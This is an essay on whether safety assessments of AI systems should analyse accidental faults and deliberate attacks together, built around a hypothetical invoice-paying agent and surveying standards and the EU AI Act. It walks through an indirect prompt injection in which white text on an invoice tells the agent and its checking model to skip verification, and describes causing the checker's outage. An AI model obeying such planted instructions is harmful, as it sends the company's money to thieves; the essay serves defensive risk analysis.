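# Combining accidental faults and deliberate attacks in safety assessments of AI systems

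## Faults, attacks and the purpose of a safety assessment

A safety assessment studies a system to decide whether the risk of harm from a stated use is low enough for that use to begin or continue. Engineers have long assessed aircraft, railways and nuclear plants in this way, and they now assess systems that contain AI models. An AI system can do the same harm whether its input is wrong by accident or was written by someone to mislead it. Safety engineers traditionally deal with accidental causes and security engineers with deliberate ones, and specialists still dispute whether one analysis should cover both.

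*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) leaves it to society, usually through its regulators, to decide what risk is acceptable after weighing the benefits against the costs. Engineers then have to make the system acceptably safe and demonstrate that it is, and safety assessment is concerned with the demonstration. Sometimes the target is a number. For the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, it was a probability of failure of one in 1,000 each time the system has to act. For flight control software, which runs continuously, Littlewood gives the example of one in a billion per flight hour. Such figures come from an analysis of the whole plant or aircraft. Targets for a language model should likewise come from assessing the model together with the records it reads, the tools it can use and the people who watch over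 it.

Suppose a company hands its supplier payments to an AI agent, a language model that can call software tools and act on the results. The agent reads suppliers' e-mails and invoices, finds each supplier in the company's vendor record and compares the bank details on the invoice with those in the record. If they match, it pays. If they differ, it searches the supplier's earlier e-mails for a notice of a change of bank. It pays the new account if it finds a notice, and otherwise pays the account in the record. It can pay sums up to $10,000 without human approval. A second language model checks each payment before it is sent, using the invoice text that the first model extracted. The loss to prevent is money sent to the wrong account.

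### Hazards, faults and attacks

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. In the invoice agent, one hazard is an approved payment order that names an account the supplier does not own. The harm occurs when the bank carries out the order, but occasionally there is none because the account no longer exists and the bank returns the money.

Many engineers describe the events that lead up to a hazard with the vocabulary of *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault can stay dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never affect the service the system delivers. Suppose a smudge on an invoice turns a 3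 into an 8. The smudge is the fault, the wrong digit in the agent's working text is the error, and the wrong payment order is the agent's failure. If the second model then blocks the order, the agent's failure remains an error inside the larger system, and the company sees no failure.

Faults without intent come in two kinds. A random fault, such as a failed component or a misprinted invoice, occurs at a rate that could in principle be estimated. A company with good records can predict roughly how many invoices will be misprinted, but not which ones. The *Random Failure* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, reproduces the text of an ISO technical report and includes human slips from inattention, stress or tiredness. Other definitions are narrower. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, Morgan (2018) responds to one that includes only hardware degradation and considers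 it incomplete, because stray photons can also flip a bit in memory.

A systematic fault is a flaw in a design or a trained model that shows up whenever a triggering input arrives. Replacing a worn part does not fix it. According to the entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, the only remedy is to change the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or a similar factor.

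An attack is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail or serve the attacker's ends, and a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. Avizienis and colleagues classify both as faults. They treat an attack as a malicious external fault, which can have an effect only if a vulnerability, an internal fault, lets it in. The internal fault is typically an honest mistake, such as a programmer's failure to check the size of a buffer. They also use "vulnerability" more broadly than security engineers tend to, and compare an intruder to physical interference that enters a device because the device lacks shielding.

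Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment, whatever the cause. Security is protection of a system against deliberate interference. Under these definitions, a theft through the invoice agent is a matter of both safety and security, since money is property. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, instead divide the two by intent and keep "safety" for unintended harm, though they acknowledge that the *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use under safety. Avizienis and colleagues restrict safety to the absence of catastrophic consequences, meaning harm that exceeds the benefit of correct service by orders of magnitude. A lost payment of $9,000 would arguably qualify, since the agent saves only a few dollars of a clerk's time on an invoice.

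Lin and colleagues explain why intent matters with the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver can recompute it to check whether noise has altered the message. The checksum is useless against someone who alters the message on purpose, because that person can compute a new one to match. The sender and receiver need a code that depends on a secret key to detect deliberate changes. Similarly, the two check digits in an IBAN, the international format for account numbers, will expose a single misread digit but not the substitution of a thief's account, which is real and has correct check digits.

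### Instructions and data in one channel

A conventional payment program keeps its rules in code and its invoices in a database, but a language-model agent has no such separation. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent runs. The agent receives one prompt from its developer and another from its user, and it may fetch documents and reason about a plan. It then writes a tool call, which names a tool and the values to give it. Ordinary software executes the call, and the result goes back into the agent's context, which is all the text the model uses to write its next words. The loop then starts again. The company's payment rules and the text of a stranger's invoice therefore end up in the same context. Separators mark where one stops and the next begins, but the model processes the whole context as a single sequence, and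 text from an untrusted source can be made to look like text from a trusted one.

NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, traces many security weaknesses of language-model applications to this missing separation. It compares the problem to the flaw behind SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor to a website types database commands into a form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by writing queries so that the database engine never treats the visitor's text as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never have an equivalent fix. He reasons that a model has no internal categories for instructions and data, and only predicts the next token, or fragment of text. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to prioritize its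 operator's instructions or by marking outside text as data, but the underlying mechanism still does not separate the two. He bases this argument on the design of present models and does not present it as a proof. He advises the people who own the risk to expect some of it to remain after every safeguard. If the system cannot tolerate that remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

This shared channel makes prompt injection possible. An attacker places text in a language model's input so that the model follows it against the wishes of its user or operator. In direct prompt injection, as NIST defines it, the attacker is the system's main user and types instructions that are combined with the more trusted ones from the developer. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker never uses the system but plants the text in a document, web page or message that the system will later take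 in. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the CV for interview. Direct injection against the invoice agent would require someone who can give it orders, presumably an employee, while anyone who can send the company an invoice can attempt indirect injection. The damage also depends on the agent's tools. David C advises designers to imagine that the attacker has direct access to them, which here means access to a tool that pays out up to $10,000 at a time.

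A faulty input is wrong, damaged, outdated or unusual with no intent behind it. Faulty inputs reach the model by the same channel as deliberate attacks. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists five failure modes that begin with the input or its context. One is prompt injection. The other four can occur without an attacker: an ambiguous or incomplete prompt, earlier text that drops out of the context because the conversation is too long, material from a field unfamiliar to the model, and conflicting instructions.

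The border between faulty input and prompt injection is not always sharp. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, a guide from the software security organisation OWASP, describes a company that puts an instruction in a job description to identify applications written by AI. An applicant who does not know about the instruction uses a language model to improve a résumé and triggers the detection. OWASP classes this as unintentional injection. Invoices contain many sentences that could have the same effect. Firms routinely write "Please disregard our previous invoice" to each other, and the sentence has the grammatical form of an attack. If it misleads the agent, the cause is a faulty input when an honest supplier wrote it and a prompt injection when a thief did.

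### Three routes to the wrong account

One supplier really has changed banks, and has e-mailed the company to say that the new details are on its invoices. The next invoice arrives as a poor scan. The agent sees that the account differs from the one in the vendor record, finds the e-mail, and correctly concludes that it should use the new account. But it misreads a 3 in the account number as an 8. The number has no check digits to expose the error, and the altered number happens to belong to somebody else. The second model receives the extracted text rather than the scan, so it does not detect the misreading and approves the payment.

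In another case the agent reads every digit correctly. The supplier has sold a division, and its old bank account went to the buyer. The supplier phoned a purchasing clerk with the new details, but the clerk was busy and never entered them. The invoice shows the new account and the vendor record shows the old one. The agent searches the e-mails for a notice, finds none, and pays the old account, as its rule requires. Avizienis and colleagues would still call this a failure, because under their definition a service can fail even when it complies with its specification, if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

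The last route begins with a thief, who copies a supplier's invoice, puts in a different account number and sends it from a new e-mail address. Under the agent's rule this fraud ought to misfire. The supplier's own e-mails contain no notice of a change, so the money would go to the supplier. But the thief has added a line in white type on the white page, invisible to a person and ordinary text to the model. The line tells the agent that the finance department has already confirmed the change, and that it should skip the search and use the details on the invoice. The agent follows it. The second model takes in the same line with the rest of the invoice, and may follow it too. (A thief who had broken into the supplier's mailbox could do without the hidden line and simply forge a notice of a new bank. That would be an attack by means of false data, with no prompt injection in it, since the agent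 would be following the company's rule and nobody else's.)

### Random triggers and systematic weaknesses

The smudge and the clerk's lapse are random faults in the engineer's sense, but the flaws in how the agent responds to them are persistent. If the model tends to misread a damaged 3 as an 8, it will keep that tendency until somebody retrains or replaces it. The rule of trusting an old record is just as persistent. The agent therefore "fails at random" only in the sense that random faults trigger its failures.

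Littlewood points out that, for ordinary software, "systematic" describes the mechanism by which a fault shows itself. A program that has failed once on a particular input will fail on it again until somebody removes the fault. The failures that users see are still uncertain, because users do not know when a triggering input will next turn up. That uncertainty is enough to justify using probability to describe systematic faults as well as random ones. For the invoice agent, the failure rate on honest invoices depends largely on how often honest suppliers send the kind of invoice that the model handles badly.

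A language model does not always produce the same output from the same input. Vinay cites experiments in which repeated runs of one prompt gave markedly different results. An invoice that triggers the failure in one run may therefore not trigger it in another. Conventional software has a similar problem with what Avizienis and colleagues call elusive faults, whose activation nobody can reliably reproduce. For an assessor, the weakness is still systematic, because it belongs to the model and remains there even when a run turns out well.

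An attacker can supply the input that triggers a fault instead of waiting for it to occur by chance. The IADC Lexicon's *Systemic Failure*, which reproduces the same ISO report, notes that deliberately applying the same conditions can bring about a systematic failure, and suggests this as a way for engineers to verify a cause. A thief can use the same method for profit. Littlewood cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were triggered so rarely that each would appear roughly once in 5,000 years of use. A user who meets inputs by chance is very unlikely to trigger such a fault, but an attacker who has found it can trigger it the same day. Those were conventional programs, and the weaknesses of a trained model may not divide into countable faults in the same way, but the reasoning does not depend on counting them.

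A good record with honest suppliers also doesn't show how the system will handle messages from a thief. Littlewood insists that a product's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that when he wrote, nobody could test a program on one selection of inputs and calculate from the results how it would do on another. A year of honest invoices is a different environment from an inbox that a thief has started writing to. The thief chooses the wording and the amount, and can reword the message and send it again if the first attempt fails. A misread scan misdirects whatever sum the supplier was owed, while a thief who knows about the $10,000 limit has little reason to ask for much less.

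## Whether to analyse faults and attacks together or apart

A smudged invoice and a forged one can both cause a payment to go to the wrong account, so a company has to decide who will look for each problem and how to combine the findings. In an integrated model, one team records accidental faults and attacks in a single diagram or table. In separate analyses, safety engineers study the faults, security engineers study the attacks, and each group writes its own report. In linked analyses, the two groups work separately but exchange results at fixed points, such as after listing what could go wrong and again before anyone builds a safeguard.

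### Who defends which structure

*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) contains a small integrated model of a drone that might crash into a person. One diagram shows possible causes of the crash, including a damaged rotor and lost messages. It also shows that a flooding attack, in which somebody swamps the drone's communications with traffic, could cause the lost messages. An engineer can therefore use the same diagram to trace the crash to a broken part or an attacker.

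Some integrated models do not mark which events are attacks. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) surveyed fourteen modelling methods in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* and found one of this kind, the component fault tree. They note that it lets engineers keep their existing software, and they think it is fair to ask whether the cause of a disruption matters. But they also point out that engineers cannot use such a model to study how safety and security measures affect each other.

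*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues for analysing faults and attacks together, using the safety engineer's methods. Security engineers use threat modelling, a systematic search for who might attack a system and how. The paper argues that threat modelling is poorly suited to measuring harm and that the usual scores for threats are subjective. It also argues that a safety assessment can often include threat modelling, because a threat is a type of hazard. If a hazard is defined as a state of the system, a threat is better described as a possible cause of a hazard, but the argument still holds.

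Examples of complete separation between faults and attacks are easier to find than arguments for it. The US National Science Foundation excluded defence against adversaries from its research programme on safe learning systems, while the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded that defence in a separate programme. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) cite both programmes as examples of a long-standing division in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for auditors, argues that attacks and unintentional failures belong in different categories because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. An auditor could accept this reason for sorting the risks separately and still study the two categories together.

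Eames and Moffett made a stronger objection in 1999, which *Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety* (Asplund, McDermid and colleagues, 2018) reports as the view that merging safety and security is fundamentally flawed because it can compromise the techniques of either discipline. Asplund and colleagues add the cost of training engineers outside their own field. They propose a form of linked analysis for computer-controlled machinery, meant to give safety and security engineers quick answers from each other early in a project. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which is about the Chinese word for both safety and security, takes a similar position: "Joint analysis does not require conceptual merger."

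The line between integrated and linked work can be hard to draw. Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues (2017), in *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods*, examined seven methods that combine the two disciplines and found that five work in sequence. One of the five, SAHARA, begins with the car industry's ordinary hazard analysis. Engineers then list possible attacks and score each for the resources and know-how it requires and for how critical it is. Only attacks critical enough to violate a safety goal receive further safety analysis. The survey counts SAHARA as integrated, but this last step looks very much like linked work, in which the two analyses exchange results at a fixed point.

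### The locked door

Whether to analyse faults and attacks together or apart depends on how safety and security affect each other in the system. Kolb and colleagues use a classification by Kriaa and colleagues with four interactions: antagonism, mutual reinforcement, conditional dependency and independence. The standard example of antagonism is a door that must be unlocked so that people can escape a fire, but locked to keep burglars out.

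The same door illustrates the rest of the classification. In mutual reinforcement, a measure for one purpose also serves the other, as when a steel door that holds back flames also resists a crowbar. In conditional dependency, a requirement for one purpose creates a requirement for the other. For example, if the lock releases whenever the fire alarm sounds, a burglar can open the door by setting off the alarm, a trick that Kolb and colleagues mention. The alarm therefore needs protection against tampering. Independence means no interaction, as with a rubber seal that keeps out smoke but makes no difference to a burglar.

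Safety and security may conflict because of the particular measure chosen, even where the two aims are compatible. For example, a bar that opens a door only from the inside lets people escape a fire and keeps most burglars out, but the designer has to know about both risks to choose it.

The invoice agent's rule creates a conflict like that of the locked door. The agent pays the old account unless it finds a notice of a change, which stops simple forgeries but also misdirected the payment owed to the supplier that had sold a division. If the agent trusted the invoice instead, that supplier would be paid, but so would a thief who forged one. The company could handle both cases by holding the payment until a clerk has phoned the supplier on a number already in the vendor record, which would take a few minutes.

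Putting faults and attacks in one diagram does not by itself reveal such conflicts. Kolb and colleagues concluded that how safety and security interact is "still ill-understood". The fourteen methods they examined mostly joined an existing safety technique to an existing security technique, and none introduced a new construct to represent the interaction.

### What separate analyses miss

The simplest argument for analysing faults and attacks together is that they cause the same harm. Qi and colleagues describe a chain in which an attacker compromises some property of a system, the system then behaves abnormally, and people or valuable assets suffer. The chain begins as a security failure and ends as a safety failure, so two teams that report on it separately may count one loss twice or value it differently. The best reply is that the teams can share one list of losses and hazards while studying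 the causes separately, because attacks call for a kind of investigation that accidents do not.

Separate analyses have more trouble with mixed causes. Suppose the second language model occasionally fails to answer, and a programmer has set the payment software to send the order anyway so that suppliers do not have to wait. An engineer who studies only faults may call this a minor problem, since the first model handles nearly all honest invoices correctly. A security tester who studies only attacks may assume that the second model is always running and count on it to stop some of the forgeries. Both conclusions are reasonable given their assumptions. But when the second model is down, forged invoices go unchecked, and a thief might be able to cause the outage by sending in a few hundred enormous documents.

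Defenders of linked analyses can reply that the engineer and the tester only need to compare assumptions, which works if one of them thinks to mention the outage. *Assuring Safety and Security* (Johnson, 2020) lists identifying risks that interact across the two domains as a remaining challenge, despite the many approaches and standards available. An integrated analysis makes overlooking the outage less likely, because the second model appears in it once, with every way of losing that model listed underneath.

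Another reason to analyse faults and attacks together is that a safeguard against one can make the other worse. *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, a review of 33 papers by Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević, gives the example of encryption, which can delay a message longer than safety allows. Similar conflicts occur inside AI models. Qi and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it, can make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

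Asplund and colleagues describe a conflict of this sort on a ship, in a slightly disguised scenario. Security engineers discovered an unsecured control that temporarily made the engines more efficient but increased long-term wear. They proposed a user name and password, with a lockout after repeated mistakes. The safety engineers objected that the crew would need the control in very stressful situations and might be in danger if it locked them out. They suggested a physical lock on the door of the room instead. With a door lock, nobody could tell afterwards who had used the control, but the security engineers considered that risk and accepted it.

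The two groups reached this compromise without a common model. In the procedure Asplund and colleagues propose, one group writes down the risk it has found, the measure it wants and the property of the data that the measure affects, such as authentication. The other group checks for a conflict in a table that links each security property to the safety properties it might disturb, then replies. The table rests largely on expert judgment, and its developers say it still needs validation.

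They also offer figures from one project, where 16% of the requirements concerned security and 5% of those interacted unexpectedly with safety, or 0.8% of all requirements. From this they infer that early exchange could save 20% of costs. They say late rework can cost up to 25 times the original, and the 20% appears to be 0.8% multiplied by that maximum, so it is closer to an upper limit than to a measured saving. The figures also give some support to separate analysis, since 95% of the security requirements had no such unexpected interaction.

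### Average loss and worst loss

The main argument for analysing faults and attacks separately is that accidents have fairly stable rates while attackers adapt. Qi and colleagues describe the difference by what each discipline tries to minimise. Let L(d, x) be the money that goes to the wrong account when the company uses design d and receives invoice x. A safety engineer minimises the expected loss by averaging L(d, x) over honest invoices, weighted by how often each kind arrives, and choosing the design with the lowest average. A security engineer minimises the worst loss, an approach called minimax, by finding the largest L(d, x) an attacker could cause under each design and choosing the design for which it is smallest.

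The two approaches can favour different designs. Suppose the company receives 50,000 honest invoices a year, and 20 of them, for $2,000 each, show a new account that is missing from the vendor record. If the agent always pays the account in the record, it misdirects $40,000 a year, an average of 80 cents per invoice. If it always pays the account on the invoice, it misdirects none of that money, so this rule has the lower expected loss on honest invoices. But it also lets a thief take up to $10,000 with every forgery. Minimax favours paying the account in the record because, if the agent obeys that rule, the money from a forged invoice goes to the real supplier, who can return it.

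Qi and colleagues remark that an accident might trigger a failure route once in a million times, while an attacker who controls the route might exploit it every time. For the invoice agent, a flaw that misdirects $10,000 once in a million honest invoices costs an average of one cent per invoice, and the company would expect to meet it once in 20 years. That average can't be used to estimate the losses from a thief who can trigger the flaw at will.

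The contrast also affects how engineers judge a safeguard. In security research, a single successful attack can discredit a defence. Qi and colleagues think this standard is too harsh for a measure meant to prevent accidents. Safety training and content filters reduce accidental harm from language models even though determined attackers get around them. An assessor should therefore report separately how well a safeguard works against accidents and against attacks, because a single verdict would hide one of the two results.

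Against the claim that accident rates are stable, Asplund and colleagues write that an accident in complex machinery may come from an unexpected build-up of circumstances, and that an unreleased design has no history from which to calculate a rate. Qi and colleagues also allow for rare surprises. The supplier of an AI system can also replace the model overnight, and a year of error counts then describes a system that no longer exists.

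Minimax gives no reason to prefer one design over another if the attacker is assumed to have unlimited powers, because such an attacker can defeat every design equally. The security engineer therefore has to state what the attacker can and cannot do, for example that it can send any invoice but cannot alter the vendor record. The result can be no more reliable than that statement.

Accidental faults and deliberate attacks can share a diagram even when they need different calculations. Chockalingam and colleagues describe a method that gives accidental events a probability and attacks a rating. If a combination of events contains both, the method keeps the probability and the rating as a pair rather than merging them into one number. The company must then decide which combinations it will tolerate. Only one of the seven methods in their survey went as far as comparing risks with a standard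 of acceptability.

Qi and colleagues take a middle position. They want every organisation that manages AI risk to adopt both the safety and security perspectives explicitly and keep them distinct, because each tends to disappear when one word covers both. In a 2023 technical report on a large language model by Touvron and colleagues, they counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", and none of the five concerned attacks on the model. This is weak evidence, since a writer can discuss attacks without using the word "security". They give a better example from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk framework for the safety of medical devices, but in 2014 it still had to issue guidance to make manufacturers consider cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues also warn of the reverse mistake, where people preoccupied with strong attackers neglect a simple measure that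 would have prevented accidents.

### Skills and shelf life

Asplund and colleagues say that analysing faults and analysing attacks require different skills, and that someone able to do one might not fully understand the other. For example, an accounts manager knows from experience which suppliers send illegible scans and which clerks forget to update records, but probably doesn't know how to hide an instruction in a PDF. If one team has to analyse both faults and attacks in one notation, it may do the less familiar analysis badly, and the result will still look complete.

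The reply is that specialists can work separately and still deliver a joint conclusion. If each group signs off separately, each may assume that the other has covered the gap. *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide from the British standards body BSI, examines common assumptions, including that approval of a system's safety always includes adequate approval of its security, and that failure is only due to malicious intent.

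Findings about attacks also go out of date faster than findings about faults. Qi and colleagues describe adversaries who constantly change their strategies, and a company may not want to reopen its whole safety assessment whenever someone publishes a new way to disguise an instruction. If the two analyses are in separate documents, the company can revise the one on attacks without changing the one on faults. But an integrated analysis doesn't have to be rewritten from scratch either. FMVEA, for example, adds attacks to a table of component failures, and Lisova and colleagues list as one of its advantages that engineers can reuse earlier results when they discover a new threat.

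Separate documents can also go out of date without anyone noticing. If the fault analysis treats the supplier's e-mails as a reliable source of bank details, it becomes wrong once thieves start breaking into suppliers' mailboxes, even though the agent has not changed. Lin and colleagues describe a related cycle, in which an attacker exploits a safety flaw and the repair introduces a new vulnerability. They call for an integrated approach throughout a system's life.

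### Positions since 2025

McDermid (2025), in *AI Safety and Security*, observes that engineers have long known that an attacker who exploits a vulnerability can endanger safety, yet the safety and security disciplines "have not been well integrated". As the basis for a research agenda, he sets out to organise the challenges and opportunities that AI brings to both, especially where their concerns overlap. According to a report in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Systems* (2025), he told the club's annual symposium that the saying "if it's not secure it's not safe" is not true in general, though the relationship between the two is strong.

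The Safety-Critical Systems Club's working group on security holds the firmer view that a system can only count as safe if it is secure enough to carry out its safety function. Tying security to the safety function narrows the disagreement a good deal, because some security failures don't affect that function. If somebody stole a list of suppliers' prices from the invoice agent, that would be a security failure, but no money would go to the wrong account. Somebody who could edit the vendor record could redirect payments, so that weakness would make the agent unsafe.

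Terminology still causes trouble. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) note that people who work on AI use "safety" to cover many kinds of harm. They return to the older usage, in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings.

British government guidance, *Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors requirements analyses* (2025), adds the people who operate the system to the analysis. It warns that unmanaged conflicts between the three kinds of analysis can introduce more failure modes, and says that engineers have had no worked examples of how to combine safety and human-factors work with security from the start of a design. Such examples would be useful because poor human performance may weaken a safety barrier or expose a vulnerability, according to *Secure by design through integrated security, safety and human factors*,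 which describes a British defence project. The clerk who never entered the supplier's new bank details came close to doing both. A legitimate payment went astray, and a colleague who has seen several such mix-ups may be quicker to believe the next unexplained change of account.

### Choosing a structure for the invoice agent

An assessor can choose between joint and separate analysis by considering whether faults and attacks share inputs or safeguards, how severe the harm could be, what data exist, who is available to do the work, and how quickly the system and its attackers change.

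Shared inputs and safeguards deserve the most weight, because they are where mixed causes and conflicting measures arise. In the invoice agent, faults and attacks share almost all of them. Smudged digits and hidden instructions arrive in the same documents, a stale vendor record causes errors in the same comparison that a forger tries to defeat, and the second model is supposed to catch errors of both kinds. Completely separate analyses would therefore be a poor choice for the agent, though they would be reasonable for a risk such as the theft of old payroll files from an unconnected server, which the security engineers could handle alone.

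The company should decide how much effort to spend looking for combinations of faults and attacks by how severe the harm could be. If a system could kill people, the risk of missing one combination might justify the expense of an integrated model of the whole system. Thirty successful forgeries at the invoice agent's $10,000 limit, before anyone reconciles the accounts, would cost $300,000. That is a serious loss for most companies, but it doesn't justify the methods used for a nuclear plant. An integrated model of the most important parts, which are the rule for changed accounts, the vendor record and the second model, should be enough.

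The company probably has years of honest invoices from which to count misprints and late changes of account, and may have no record of an attempted prompt injection. It can still list faults and attacks in one table, but it shouldn't invent an annual rate for attacks just to fill every row.

If the company has the accounts manager and can afford an outside security tester for two weeks, each should analyse what they know. If the accounts manager has to do the whole analysis, the best substitute is to go through the system twice, once imagining careless suppliers and once imagining a thief who has read the payment rules.

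The pace of change is a weaker reason to separate the two analyses here than it would be for a conventional program. New attacks will make the tester's findings outdated first, but a new version of the language model may read damaged digits and respond to hidden text differently, which would make both analyses outdated at once.

For this company, linked analyses with a small integrated model at the centre fit best. The accounts manager and the tester should agree on the hazards before they start, and meet again before anyone builds a safeguard and whenever the model, the payment rules or the $10,000 limit changes. Suppose that at the second meeting the tester proposes a filter that deletes any text too faint for a person to see. The accounts manager points out that some suppliers send scans so pale that the filter might delete a digit from a genuine account number. They could agree that the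 filter will send every invoice with faint text to a clerk instead of deleting anything.

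## What standards and law require

The invoice company was free to choose linked analyses, but makers of industrial controls, cars and some AI systems are subject to standards and laws. Most of these require someone to consider attacks as well as accidents. None of the main ones requires a single diagram or table for both, though some make it hard to justify two analyses with no links between them.

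A standard binds a company only when a law, regulator or contract requires it, or when the company claims to conform to it. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) describes its publications as "recommendations for international use" in the foreword to its draft *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). Within a standard, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims conformity, and "should" marks advice. Technical reports, which have TR in their numbers, contain only information and advice. Technical specifications (TS) and publicly available specifications (PAS) can contain requirements, but committees may publish them with less agreement than a full standard needs.

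### Industrial controls

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high. The current edition dates from 2010, and the 2025 draft is part 1 of its replacement. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* forecasts the new edition for early 2027. That date is rough, because the association also expected a voting draft in early 2026, but IEC had already sent part 1 out for a vote in February 2025.

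Both editions require engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during the hazard and risk analysis, so an analysis limited to broken parts and operators' slips would not conform. The draft contains no other requirements of its own on malicious action and refers engineers to other standards for cybersecurity. If a cybersecurity assessment has found a reasonably foreseeable risk, the draft calls protective measures essential in every relevant phase of the system's life, but does not specify what they should be.

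The standard mainly concerns harm to people and the environment, though engineers may also use it for systems that protect equipment or products. If the invoice company used it, the safety engineer would have to list "a thief sends false bank details" among the causes of a wrong payment. The safety engineer could then pass that entry from the list of hazards to a security engineer, which would make this a linked analysis.

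IEC 61508 treats random and systematic faults differently. For random faults, engineers can estimate how often hardware will fail, but the draft lets them claim no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands for a single safety system, or one in a billion hours if the system works continuously. IEC concedes that engineers generally cannot quantify the probability of systematic faults, but it allows them to claim that a safety function has met its target if they have satisfied all the requirements. Since those requirements barely address attacks, such a claim is poor evidence of how well the system would withstand one.

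The draft also limits which AI software the standard covers, using three classes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. It covers class I software, which engineers can develop and check with existing safety standards. Class II software needs further methods, but suitable ones are known, and the draft covers it in combination with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, the specification that follows up the technical report. For class III software, nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods, and engineers can apply the standard's safety levels only to the hardware that runs the software. A language model that decides where money goes probably belongs in class III, because engineers have no agreed way to show that it will ignore a hidden instruction.

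ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses both accidents and attacks as risk factors. It covers changes in the system's environment, hardware problems, and inputs deliberately designed to mislead the model. Because it is a technical report, it does not require anyone to analyse accidents and attacks together.

IEC TR 63069 covers how safety and security engineers should coordinate. Armato, Khatun and Fischer (2026), in *An Integrated Failure and Threat Mode and Effect Analysis (FTMEA) Framework*, summarise its principle as compatibility, meaning that security measures should protect safety functions against threats and neither discipline's measures should undermine the other's. Two teams can achieve this without a common model, as the safety and security engineers did with the ship's engine control. IEC separates the two subjects more for machinery, where its safety standard IEC 62061 leaves specific security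 measures to a separate report, IEC TR 63074.

### Cars and automated driving

The car industry divides the causes of harm among several standards. ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough, as when an AI algorithm mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers attacks. If a car brakes when it shouldn't, the cause might fall under ISO 26262 (a failed sensor), ISO 21448 (the shadow) or ISO/SAE 21434 (a forged message).

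ISO 26262 requires a company to maintain effective communication between its safety and cybersecurity engineers, but lets each group use its own method. Armato and colleagues find that ISO/SAE 21434 gives too little attention to the interface with safety. They also include ISO/TS 5083:2025, the specification for the safety of automated driving, among texts that acknowledge the interaction but often give no prescriptive, quantitative method for analysing it. Armato and both colleagues work at the car supplier Bosch and are proposing such a method, so they have a reason to stress the gap. A standard can also sensibly require two teams to communicate without giving them a quantitative method for analysing what they find.

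ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance and requirements for AI in road vehicles. Its scope covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs from an AI component, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Attacks are not among these causes, so a carmaker would still need ISO/SAE 21434 to deal with them.

These ISO documents are voluntary. In countries that have made UN Regulation No. 155 part of their law, however, manufacturers need official approval of their vehicles' cybersecurity and must have a cybersecurity management system that includes risk assessment. An assessor of an automated car should therefore keep evidence for approval separate from evidence of conformity to a standard, even where the same tests supply both.

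### The NIST framework

Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and meant for organisations of every kind. It lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI, but addresses both through the same four activities, called govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation first assigns responsibilities, then describes the system and its risks, measures those risks and decides what to do about them.

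The framework's idea of resilience covers both accidents and attacks, because it includes coping with unexpected events and with hostile use. The invoice agent's handling of a smudged digit would come under reliability and resilience, and its handling of a hidden instruction under security and resilience. The framework also expects organisations to consider trade-offs between these characteristics. A company could follow the framework with either an integrated model or linked analyses, and nobody certifies that its choice is correct.

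### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding, and EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists it as in force. Its Articles 9 and 15 apply only to high-risk systems, which are regulated products, safety components of such products, or systems that serve a purpose in a listed area. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, lists areas including employment, education, critical infrastructure and access to essential services. Paying suppliers is not a listed area. The recruiter's model that reads CVs, where an applicant might hide an instruction, is very probably high-risk. According to the draft guidelines, human oversight would not change that, and a chain of AI systems that jointly influence a decision counts as one system.

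Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run one risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must adopt measures that bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and update the assessment with what it learns once the system is on the market. The article does not set up a separate process for attacks.

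The Act also requires the provider, when choosing measures, to consider how the requirements for high-risk systems interact and to strike a suitable balance between them. These requirements include those in Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For example, if a filter against hidden text in CVs also deleted part of an honest applicant's employment history, the provider would have to take that into account.

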